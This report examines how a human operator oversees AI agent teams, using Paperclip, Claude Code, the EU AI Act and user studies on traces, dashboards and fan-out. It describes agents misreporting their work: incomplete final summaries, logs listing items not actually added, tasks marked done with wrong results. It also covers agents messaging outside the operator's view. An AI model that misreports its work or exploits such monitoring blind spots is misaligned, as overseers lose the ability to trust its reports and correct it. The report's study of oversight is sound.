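# Human oversight of AI agent teams: what an operator at the top can see and control

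## Agent teams and the person in charge of them

An AI agent team is a group of AI agents that divide a task among themselves, work on the parts at the same time and exchange results and messages. The operator is the human at the top of the team, who sets its goals and can approve, redirect or stop its work. Such teams write software, research questions on the web and, in some products, handle the daily work of a small business. Engineers who run pipelines and waterworks have long used a similar arrangement called supervisory control, in which machinery runs its own control loop and a person checks on it from time to time and changes its instructions. AI agents complicate this arrangement because they also make plans, write instructions for other agents and describe their own progress in prose.

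### What an agent is and how a team fits together

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. The model receives a goal and some text about its situation. It writes a few lines of reasoning, known as its written reasoning or chain of thought, and then requests a tool, for instance to run a command, fetch a web page or send a message. A program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model chooses its next step. The loop ends when the model treats the task as finished or when something outside stops it. The agent's trace is the stored record of its written reasoning, messages, tool calls and results. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes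 an agent more loosely, as something that takes in input from its environment and acts on it, and states that the term has no legal definition.

In Anthropic's research system, one lead agent splits the work, assigns it and reports to the human. It reads the user's question, forms a plan and saves the plan to memory, because the text it has in view gets cut off beyond 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It then creates worker agents and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and limits on its task. The workers search and send back condensed findings. The lead agent then either creates more workers or ends the search and passes everything to a final agent that adds the citations. In that 2025 version, the lead agent had to wait for each batch of workers to finish and could not steer them in the meantime. The workers could not coordinate with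 each other.

Later designs loosen this. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature of its coding agent Claude Code, describes a lead agent, several "teammates", a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and no agent can start a task that depends on unfinished work. The lead agent can assign tasks, or a teammate that has finished one can claim the next available task. A file lock keeps two agents from claiming the same task. The operator can message each teammate directly. Teammates can also message each other by name, so their messages can bypass both the lead agent and the operator. Anthropic still labels the feature experimental and turns it off by default.

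A team of agents working in parallel can finish sooner and handle more text than a single agent. Anthropic cut the time for complex research questions by up to 90% by having the lead agent launch three to five workers at once and each worker use several tools at once. Each added agent also brings its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can keep in view. In Anthropic's internal research test, a team with a Claude Opus 4 lead and Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2%. These models are long out of date, and the result is weaker evidence for the value of teamwork than it seems. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance by itself, and Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. Teams use about fifteen times as many tokens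 as a chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many.

The Claude Code manual also argues that a single agent looking for the cause of a fault tends to settle on the first plausible explanation, whereas several agents with rival theories can try to refute one another. This is reasonable, but the manual gives no measurements to support it. It advises against teams for sequential work, edits to the same file and tasks with many dependencies. It recommends starting with three to five teammates, and with only three even for fifteen independent tasks, because each extra agent adds messages and possible conflicts. An early version of the research system sometimes created 50 workers for a simple question.

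### Paperclip and its "board operator"

Paperclip is open-source software for running a team of agents as though it were a company. It had about 79,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub in August 2026; stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest more than use. Paperclip gives the human in charge an explicit role. Its *Glossary* calls this person the "board operator", who owns the company, sets its goal and can overrule any agent. Every employee is an agent with a role, a manager, a spending limit and a configuration that determines how it runs.

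The agents form a strict tree, and only the chief executive agent at the top reports to the human operator. Paperclip's *Building Your Org Structure* gives the example of a chief executive with two managers below it, a technical manager with two engineers and a marketing manager with one writer. The chief executive agent reads the company's goal and proposes a strategy. Once the operator approves it, the agent creates broad tasks for the managers, who break them into subtasks for their own reports. The workers post updates in a comment thread on each task and mark it done when they finish. Managers review the finished subtasks before they close their own tasks, and the chief executive agent reports progress to the operator. Problems go up the same tree, so a blocked engineer's problem goes first to the technical manager. The operator only has to approve the strategy and new hires, watch the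 dashboard and step in when something gets stuck.

Paperclip's agents work in heartbeats, short working periods that start when a schedule or an event wakes them. According to Paperclip's overview of its core concepts, the event can be a new task, a mention in a comment, the operator's click on a button or the outcome of an approval request. The agent then checks its identity and assignments, picks and claims a task, works on it, posts an update and stops. If two agents claim the same task at the same moment, the software rejects one of the claims.

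Paperclip describes itself as a "control plane". It keeps the organization chart, task list, spending records and schedule, while the agents run elsewhere, in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or any other program that can exchange messages with it. A connector called an adapter links the two. This separation lets one operator manage agents from competing suppliers on one chart, but it also means that Paperclip can show only what comes back through the adapter. If an agent changes a file or sends an email and the adapter returns no trace of it, the operator can't see that action in Paperclip.

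Paperclip uses "operator" in two senses. The board operator is the person with the power to overrule. "Operator" is also one of the software's four user access roles, alongside owner, admin and viewer, and there it means only someone who may assign work.

Paperclip compares the operator to a company's board of directors. Like a board, which learns about the company largely from the executives it oversees, an operator who talks only to the chief executive agent learns about the team from that agent's summaries. Boards meet only a few times a year, which is slow but workable because the people they oversee take days or weeks to make decisions. Agents act in seconds, so a team can finish or ruin a project before the operator next checks on it. But the operator can inspect and intervene more directly than a director can. Paperclip keeps a full transcript of every heartbeat, and the operator can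 open any of them or terminate any agent without going through its manager.

### Observing, directing and intervening

Observing means finding out what the agents are doing, from a summary, a task thread or a full trace. Directing means changing what they will do next by setting a goal, rewriting a task or sending a directive. A directive is any instruction from the operator meant to change what agents do. Intervening means interrupting work already under way. Paperclip lets the board operator pause, resume or permanently terminate any agent, move a task to another agent and override a spending limit.

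The academic literature usually defines the job more narrowly. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to reduce risks sufficiently. This definition leaves out directing the work, since the overseer it describes is a safeguard. The operator of an agent team is both a safeguard and the person who wants the work done.

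That double role can affect whether the oversight works. In a talk at the seminar, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz named three conditions for an effective overseer: enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. An operator can have power without the relevant facts, such as a perfect stop button but no idea which of twenty agents is deleting files. Another might read every trace, but an hour too late to act on it. An operator's intentions may also fit the role poorly, because a deadline gives them a reason to let a doubtful action pass that an outside inspector would not have.

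The operator can also oversee any single action in two ways, which Anne Lauber-Rönsberg described in the customary terms when she presented the legal perspective at the seminar that Langer and colleagues organized. A human in the loop approves the system's output before it takes effect, so inattention delays the work. A human on the loop monitors the process and can intervene, but the work goes ahead without approval, so the agents can do harm before someone notices and the stop takes effect.

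Most real arrangements mix the two. Paperclip puts the operator in the loop for the initial strategy and for each new agent that another agent wants to hire. These requests wait in an approval queue, and the operator is on the loop for nearly everything else. Claude Code starts new teammates without asking the user to confirm, so a team can form that nobody requested. However, a teammate's requests for permission to edit files or run commands appear in the lead agent's window, where the human has to answer them. If the user has switched off those prompts for the lead agent, they are also off for every teammate it creates, so one setting moves the user from in the loop to on the loop for the whole team.

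A step can also look like an approval gate, where an agent must wait for permission before it acts, without anyone reviewing what the agent plans to do. Claude Code can require a teammate to submit a plan before it starts work, but according to Anthropic, the software approves the plan in the lead agent's session as soon as it arrives, and neither the lead agent nor the human reviews it. An operator can likewise be on the loop in name only. Paperclip advertises a company that works while its owner sleeps, but a sleeping operator can't intervene, so control during those hours depends on the gates and limits the operator set beforehand.

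### Article 14 as a yardstick

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal list of what an overseer should be able to do. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it obliges the provider, the company that develops the system, to deliver it in a form that makes oversight possible. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text as amended in July 2026, the people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

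- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the human tendency to rely too much on a system's output, known as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

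Some of these demands are harder to meet with an agent team than they look. Understanding one agent is not enough to understand the team, since Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could change the workers' behaviour in unpredictable ways. Reaching a "safe state" also takes more than stopping an agent, because other agents may keep building on the work it left unfinished.

The AI Act's provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks. It requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, but an overseer can be aware of it and still approve whatever appears on the screen. There is also no agreed test yet of whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists as unsolved the questions of when oversight counts as effective and when an overseer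 understands a system's limitations well enough. Lauber-Rönsberg left open how to put the requirement into practice for more autonomous, agentic systems.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The first duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the National Law Review dates to 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

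Many agent teams will remain outside the high-risk category even then. The Act has no separate class for agents, and its oversight duties apply to an agent only if its intended use is high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the sensitive areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic practices. A team that writes code or advertisements for a web shop would normally fall outside these areas.

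Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, though, which is harder to determine for general-purpose products. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding consultation text, treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A user who changes a system's intended purpose from one that is not high-risk to one that is can also become subject to the provider's obligations. An operator who uses a general-purpose team to rank job applicants may therefore have to supply the means of oversight as well as use them.

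## What the operator's screen shows

The AI Act requires that an overseer be able to detect anomalies, which is possible only if some sign of them reaches the screen. Agents produce far more text than one person can read, so the software condenses it in stages. The most detailed record is the trace of each working period. The next level is a short summary, usually in the agent's own words, and the top level is a dashboard of counts and status labels. Paperclip is designed for the operator to start from the dashboard and open the rest when something looks wrong. A fault that does not affect the dashboard can therefore remain in a trace that nobody opens.

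### From a failed tool call to a dashboard card

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary failure. A user asked a coding agent to compare two techniques for building a chat application and present the comparison as a web page. The agent gave each technique to a helper agent, and three of the second helper's tool calls failed. First, a web search hit a rate limit, a cap on the number of requests in a given time, but later searches went through and the failure did no damage. Then the helper tried to save its notes by putting the whole text into one command, which the system rejected as too long. Finally, it called a file-writing tool it didn't have. The research was complete, but the web page never appeared.

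A person can work this out from the trace, which contains the exact command, the error message and everything the agent tried afterwards. In Paperclip, the transcript of a heartbeat serves the same purpose. According to Paperclip's manual page *Agents*, the operator can also read the settings the agent started with (except passwords and keys) and the program's raw output.

A failed call on the screen is hard to interpret because most failed calls are routine. *LH-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on turning designs into working websites, counted 590 errors in 96 runs, about six per run, and the agents corrected 70% of them without help. They recovered from more than 85% of errors when the message identified the fault precisely, as a compiler's does, but from only 17% when they had to guess at a configuration problem. Counting errors doesn't help much either. *Terminal Agents Suffice for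 Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar error rates in the tasks an agent completed and the tasks it failed.

An operator learns more from what an agent does after an error than from the error itself. *StateMirror* (2026) examined tool calls that referred to things that did not exist, such as an invented file path. Agents that recovered needed a median of three steps. In 30% of cases, the agent never retried the call, carried on for a median of 18 more steps and eventually failed the task. An operator who sees only the red error mark can't tell these outcomes apart.

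The summary leaves out most of those steps. Paperclip shows two or three lines from the result of an agent's latest run on that agent's page. In the case Yan and colleagues describe, the full closing summary was good and included the causes and a recommendation to give the agent write access. A three-line excerpt could have included that recommendation, or only a statement that the research was finished.

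*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much agents' final messages leave out by comparing them with the logs of the agents' tool calls in 5,115 coding sessions by real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median final message contained four claims. On average, the final message mentioned 9.4% of the session's actions.

That figure overstates the problem, because the method credits each claim with at most one action. A sentence about editing ten files counts as a single edit, and a report with four claims could never cover more than four of 59 actions. A useful summary also has to be short. More troubling for an operator, the share of actions a report omits hardly helps predict whether developers will later change or remove the agent's code. Reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where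 they did than in other sessions. These figures cover omissions but not false claims, such as a report that tests passed when the agent never ran them.

According to Paperclip's *Activity Log*, the activity feed records changes in the company: task status changes, comments, assignments, approvals and budget events. Each entry gives the time, who or what caused the change, and details such as the old and new values. The feed omits the agent's reasoning and individual tool calls, so when a tool call fails, it may show only that a heartbeat ended. Paperclip keeps the feed permanently, while run transcripts can disappear from view as newer ones arrive. Months later, an operator could still find out which agent closed a task, but perhaps not which command had failed along the way.

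The dashboard reduces events to counts. Paperclip's *Dashboard*, the technical description of the data behind the cards, describes an example company with four active agents, one running and none in error. The company has 12 open tasks, including three in progress and two blocked, and eight finished tasks. The error count covers agents whose last run failed or left them in an error state. A heartbeat can contain several failed tool calls and still end normally, and the count then stays at zero.

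Suppose the helper agent with the missing tool worked for this company. If it marked its task as blocked, the number of blocked tasks on the dashboard would rise from two to three, and the operator would have a reason to look. If it marked the task as done, the number of finished tasks would rise from eight to nine, even though the web page was missing.

### What a 30-second check can reveal

Four cards at the top of Paperclip's dashboard show agents, tasks in progress, the month's spending and pending approvals, with the activity feed below or beside them. An agent is "active" when it is ready to work, "running" during a heartbeat, "error" when its last heartbeat failed and "paused" when the operator or a spending limit has stopped it. According to Paperclip's guide *The Dashboard*, a check takes about 30 seconds once the company has been running for a few days. The middle column below is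 based on that guide's list of warning signs, and the right-hand column is inferred from what the counts measure.

| Part of the dashboard | Faults a quick check can reveal | Faults that leave it looking healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent states | An agent is in error or has paused unexpectedly | An agent runs normally but has misunderstood its task |
| Tasks | Nothing has been in progress for hours, or too many tasks are blocked | An agent marks a task as done although the result is wrong |
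| Monthly spending | Costs jump suddenly or hit a limit | A cheap action does expensive damage, such as deleting customer records |
| Pending approvals | Requests pile up | An agent does harm through an action that needs no approval |
| Activity feed | Long silences or repeated failures | Agents post steady updates about useless work |

The software can detect the faults in the middle column without understanding the work, because it only has to check whether a process has crashed, a task has run too long or a total has passed a limit. Someone has to compare the result with what the operator wanted to detect confident but wrong work, because the counts on the dashboard don't show whether the two match.

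The operator has to interpret even the faults that are visible on the screen. Paperclip's *Watching Agents Work* gives three usual causes for an agent that has been running for more than 30 minutes: the task is complex, the agent is caught in a loop, or the connection to the model is slow. All three carry the same "running" label. The guide advises opening the transcript to see whether it is still updating. That identifies a stalled run, but an agent in a loop also keeps producing text, so the operator has to read some of it to tell whether the agent is looping. A task can also stay "in progress" for hours while its agent completes one heartbeat after another and changes nothing. According to its release notes, Paperclip has since added a watchdog that flags silent runs and stalled reviews for the operator.

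A separate page gathers whatever needs a human decision into one ranked queue, including failed runs, blocked tasks, agents' questions, budget alerts and approvals, so the operator doesn't have to check each list in turn. Paperclip's *Decisions* warns that items leave the queue once the underlying work no longer needs attention, so it is not an archive. Operators can also snooze items or filter the list, and a filtered queue can be empty while work is still waiting. With no filters on, an empty queue means that neither the software nor an agent has flagged a problem, and an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to flag one.

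### What people find when they open the trace

To catch wrong work, the operator has to look below the dashboard, and better displays help people find information there. Yan and colleagues asked 20 people with experience of coding agents about ten recorded runs, including where an error was or what had caused it. With ordinary text logs, participants answered 76% of the questions correctly and took about 100 seconds per question. With a diagram of the run as a branching tree, they answered 95% correctly and took 44 seconds. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found something similar with eight participants, who took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. Their software shows the same run at several levels of detail, as a feed of events, a timeline and a console of commands.

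Both teams were testing their own software, and Zhao and colleagues told participants where to look for the relevant information. More importantly, the questions were about what had happened in a run. An operator also needs to know whether the result is right, which a clear record of the steps may not show.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this harder judgement, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent uses websites while a panel shows its plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots.

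In the first study, participants used this step-by-step trace while running three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that timed out or failed technically, human and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to an online shopping cart, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes from a website, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza attempt, the log listed three items as added but the cart held two, and the participant believed the log. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Most participants complained that the text was wordy or repetitive, and several concentrated on the final result instead.

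The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to use them to judge finished answers. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions. A short text with citations explained the answer and linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification.

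Each summary came with its own three tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The specification also took longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Still, the participants' explanations are consistent with the results. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can show that an agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page.

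For the last study, the team built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and users could click through to the passage or screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

The paper reports effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface instead of 271 (g = -0.65). Across all answers, they were only 12 seconds faster on average (g = -0.29). Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48.

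The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with the plain trace and the same number with the new interface. Accuracy improved only because they rejected two fewer correct answers. Their confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The green ticks may have contributed to this, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick.

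These studies were small, and their numbers are rough. The 95% confidence intervals for speed and accuracy include zero, and the one for confidence in missed errors only just excludes it. The last two studies covered a single agent's finished work on questions the researchers could mark as right or wrong. Participants in the last study also knew they were there to check, had about five minutes for each answer and could repeat the task in a browser. An operator with several agents and other work has less time for each result, and so could well miss a larger share of errors in daily use.

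### Watching the work as it happens

Live viewing gives the operator a chance to catch a mistake before other agents build on it. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, an assumption that affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed. The software had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Paperclip shows the transcript of a running heartbeat live, next to a button that cancels the run. An operator who spots a misunderstanding in the transcript or in the agent's comments can reply in the task's thread, where mentioning the agent can wake it at once.

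When agents work as a team, live messages also show which agent asked which for what, which is hard to reconstruct from separate summaries. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), people who build such systems suggested showing these messages as a chat or a flow diagram. In July 2026, Paperclip introduced a simpler view, a timeline of when each agent worked and how work passed between them (*v2026.707.0*, 2026).

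Watching an agent live requires someone to be present and read quickly. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), seven participants had trouble following a web page and the agent's messages about it at the same time. One mistook a text description of the page's structure for the agent's reasoning and then gave a wrong account of what the agent had done. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 developers. Most reviewed a run after it had finished, while others watched the steps of ambiguous or risky tasks.

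Watching live is even harder with several agents. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agent terminals open at once. Adomaitis calls this a "remarkably poor" interface because it doesn't show how a decision in one terminal affects work in another. Developers in *ParallelPilot* (2026) built makeshift control rooms out of such windows and still missed updates.

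### Agents that run elsewhere

An operator sometimes has no trace to open, as when Paperclip hands work to an agent on a remote server through an adapter that sends one web request and waits for a reply. Paperclip's *HTTP*, the manual page for this adapter, advises that the remote service reply with a success code once it has accepted the request, even if the work is not complete. Paperclip treats any other reply as a failure. A success therefore shows only that the message arrived, and the agent may hardly have started. An earlier version of the page called the method "fire-and-forget" and advised against it for operators who want to watch runs in real time.

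The remote service can report back to Paperclip later, but its developers decide what it reports. If it sends only finished tasks, the operator doesn't see failed attempts or abandoned approaches. When no report arrives, the operator can't tell whether nothing happened or nothing was reported. The spending card adds up only recorded costs, so a remote service that reports none makes the team look cheaper than it is.

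One remedy is to ask for evidence with each report. *Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard built for agents that work in different programs and accounts. An agent that finishes a task files a short "receipt" with its result, the supporting files, any obstacle and the next step. The software accepts the receipt only if the item is on the project's checklist and the files are in the project and match their digital fingerprints. A separate agent writes the checklist, so the agents doing the work can't choose how their success is measured.

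Progress is then a simple sum. In the team's simulated example, a set of 30 test runs makes up 30% of a project, so each run is worth one percentage point. When an agent files a receipt for six more runs, progress rises from 58.4% to 64.4%. The dashboard shows progress backed by receipts as a dark bar and the agents' earlier estimates as a lighter one, so the operator can see how much of the total is a guess.

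A fingerprint proves only that a file is the one the agent submitted, not that the tests were the right ones or that the agent read their results correctly. The checklist matters just as much. In one of the team's projects, all 30 component checks had passed, but the project stood at 25% because the parts still had to be put together and tested as a whole. So far the evidence for the design comes from daily use in the team's own laboratory, without a controlled comparison. One of its workspaces held 36 projects in early November 2026, ten of which were blocked or waiting for a person's decision.

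## How many agents one person can follow

A complete trace helps the operator only if someone has time to read it, and agents write much faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* cites measurements of coding agents that produce 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second, compared with about 5.3 for an adult reader. The reading figure assumes 238 words a minute, the average for English non-fiction, and three-quarters of a word per token. Ten agents that each write 40 tokens a second produce 400 tokens a second. A person who did nothing but read could read about 1.3% of that text.

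The calculation assumes that the agents never pause. The original measurements come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The models generated text for only 41% of the time they took to answer a request, and tools were running for most of the rest. Ten agents generating text 41% of the time would together write about 164 tokens a second, and a person could read about 3% of the text. A single agent would still write three times as fast as a person reads.

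The operator can't read some of this output because both products store the model's reasoning in encrypted form. In Codex, that reasoning makes up about 41% of the tokens produced. The operator may also have to check what an agent read. In a median step, an agent wrote 214 tokens and took in 875 new ones, such as a tool's results or part of a file.

Developers already read selectively. *ParallelPilot* cites an Anthropic report that one user task leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words, which would take 13 minutes to read. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the average request took 4.3 minutes, and developers typically sent their next message 1.4 minutes after the agent finished. That is enough time to read about 330 words, although many requests are short and produce little text.

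### How long an agent can work alone

An operator can skip most of the text if each agent works well alone for a while. Robotics researchers use this idea to estimate fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully at work at once. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns to something else. In the paper's simplest example, a robot drives in one direction until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get the robot going again.

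A full cycle consists of one neglect time (NT) and one interaction time (IT). The robot takes up the person's attention for IT / (NT + IT) of that cycle, and fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into one person's time:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose an AI agent can work for 12 minutes before it needs the operator, and each interaction takes 3 minutes. The operator can then look after five agents, because while one works for 12 minutes, the operator can spend 3 minutes with each of the other four.

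The "+ 1" in the formula is the agent the operator is dealing with at that moment, which the formula counts as working. A year later, Olsen and Wood pointed out in *Fan-out* that whether it is working depends on the machine. A car moves while its driver steers, but the driver can't look away, so fan-out is one. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up and then runs for days. An AI agent that has stopped to ask a question is like the factory robot, because it does nothing until it gets an answer. The operator in the example could still look after five agents, but only four would be working at a time.

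Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command, which was usually a minor part. If waiting and switching between agents add 3 minutes to each interaction in the example, the formula gives 12 / 6 + 1, and fan-out falls from five to three. A larger team makes each interaction longer, since the operator has more agents to check and more unfinished problems to remember.

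Neglect time is harder to measure. Olsen and Wood first measured it by leaving simulated robots alone until they stopped making progress. The result was consistently too high, because users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and gave robots short tasks when they didn't trust them with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its user thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated the number of robots a person could handle.

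With AI agents, the operator can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how long an agent can be left alone. A robot that hits a tree stops, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working and posting updates. If the operator measures neglect time as the time until the agent stops or asks for help, the formula gives the number of agents the operator can keep busy, which is larger than the number they can keep working on the right task.

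Longer instructions can increase neglect time, but they also take longer to write. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that accepts orders in formal logic. The robot might run alone for much longer, but the user could spend so much time writing the logic that fan-out falls. The same applies to an operator who writes a ten-page specification for a job that takes an agent five minutes.

In the coding-agent sessions in *TraceLab*, the median request took 38 seconds and the agent's median wait for the developer was 1.4 minutes, which gives a fan-out of about 1.5. A request of 6.4 minutes, longer than nine in ten of those recorded, would give 5.6 with the same wait. These are rough estimates, because a developer may spend part of the wait on something else. They suggest that an operator needs to hand out long tasks to benefit from a larger team.

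Experiments with robots have produced a similar range. *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out of 1.66 in a simulated search-and-rescue task for a robot that could not plan for itself, and 2.30 for one that could. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns from adding robots beyond about eight, and expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

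### Why requests pile up

The formula is exact only if the agents need the operator at evenly spaced times. In practice, three agents may ask for help in the same minute and none in the next ten, and the operator can't save the idle minutes for later. Requests therefore start to queue well before the operator is fully busy.

The table shows the effect in the same example, calculated with a standard queueing model that is usually explained with one mechanic who repairs several machines. Each agent works for an average of 12 minutes and then needs an average of 3 minutes of the operator's time, but both times vary at random. Switching between agents takes no time.

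| Agents | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for the operator | Agents at work on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 minutes | 2.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 minutes | 3.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 9.8 minutes | 3.9 |
| 10 | 99% | 15.2 minutes | 4.0 |

With five agents, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, yet the average request still waits almost four minutes. Going from five agents to ten adds less than one working agent on average and quadruples the average wait. The average number of working agents can't rise above four, because the operator can answer at most one request every 3 minutes and each answer keeps one agent working for 12 minutes.

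An agent that has stopped only loses time while it waits for the operator, but one that is still running and doing damage will keep doing it until the operator gets to it. To reach such an agent quickly, the operator has to keep some time free, which means running fewer agents than the formula allows.

An operator can follow even fewer agents when the agents depend on one another. If one agent needs a result from another that is waiting for the operator, both are idle. A decision about one agent's work may also affect the others, so each interaction takes the operator longer. Five agents form ten pairs that could conflict, and ten agents form 45.

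Of the 14 developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot*, 11 split their code and tasks so that agents would not touch each other's output. One of them said that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Some jobs don't benefit from more agents. Olsen and Goodrich note that if there are only two targets to find, a third robot is pointless, and that robots starting from the same corner get in each other's way.

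### One commander and a hundred robots

In OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one person directed far more machines than these calculations allow. The programme tested swarms of small drones and ground vehicles at army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker studied two "swarm commanders" at the last exercise, in November 2021, and concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) that one person can. On the main measurement days, the commander on duty used a virtual-reality headset to direct 81 to 93 real robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones. The robots searched a mock town for printed tags that stood for hostile fighters, explosives and pieces of intelligence.

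Software estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from sensor readings of their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and of the noise around them. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates were high enough to count as overload. Visual demands may well be the largest part of the workload for someone who controls a swarm through a headset, but the commanders couldn't wear an eye tracker under theirs, so the researchers used averages from an existing model for that part. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and speech data was missing for several shifts.

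The commanders directed a hundred robots through a plan and group orders rather than following each robot. The team wrote the plan in advance and tested it in simulation, and the commander started each phase with a signal. The commander could also choose a tactic, such as surveying a particular building, and let the software pick suitable robots nearby. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another OFFSET paper, explains that a single command to many robots spreads the interaction time across all of them. If a 3-minute order sets ten agents to work, it takes only 0.3 minutes of the operator's time per agent. With a neglect time of 12 minutes, fan-out rises from 5 to 41.

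The operator of an AI agent team can also give one order to many agents by setting a goal for the lead agent, but the agents then produce separate results. If the operator spends 2 minutes checking each result, the interaction time is 2.3 minutes per agent and fan-out drops to about six. Checking took little effort in OFFSET because software could recognize a tag and show it on the commander's map, but an operator has no comparable signal when a market analysis is wrong.

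Other conditions at the exercise were also favourable. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, and each spent three to eight hours a week using its interface. Other people swapped batteries, looked after the vehicles and watched for safety problems. The robots chose from a prepared set of tactics, and a drone put out of action in the scenario flew itself back to the launch area. AI agents decide many of their steps as they go, so the operator can't rehearse them in the same way.

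Adams and colleagues show that a trained person can start and redirect a large number of machines on a well-prepared mission. They measured the commanders' workload but not how many of the robots' mistakes the commanders noticed, so their study provides little evidence about whether one person could check the work of a hundred AI agents. With thousands of agents, even brief checks become impossible, and control depends mainly on limits set before the work starts.

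### What developers manage in practice

The most direct evidence on AI agents comes from *ParallelPilot*, which reports interviews and an experiment at Microsoft. The 14 people interviewed in June 2026 were mostly researchers, engineers and research interns, and ten of them had run parallel coding sessions more than 30 times. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. The most sessions each person had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who had given 20 small, separate problems to agents in the cloud.

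The 14 developers typically started another session because they were tired of waiting for the first. By their own estimates, they spent an average of 45% of their coding time with several sessions, 49% with one and 6% without AI. All of them said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took extra work. One said that by the time they got back to the first window, they had forgotten what they had told the agent there. The developers stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but the developers missed these events most often.

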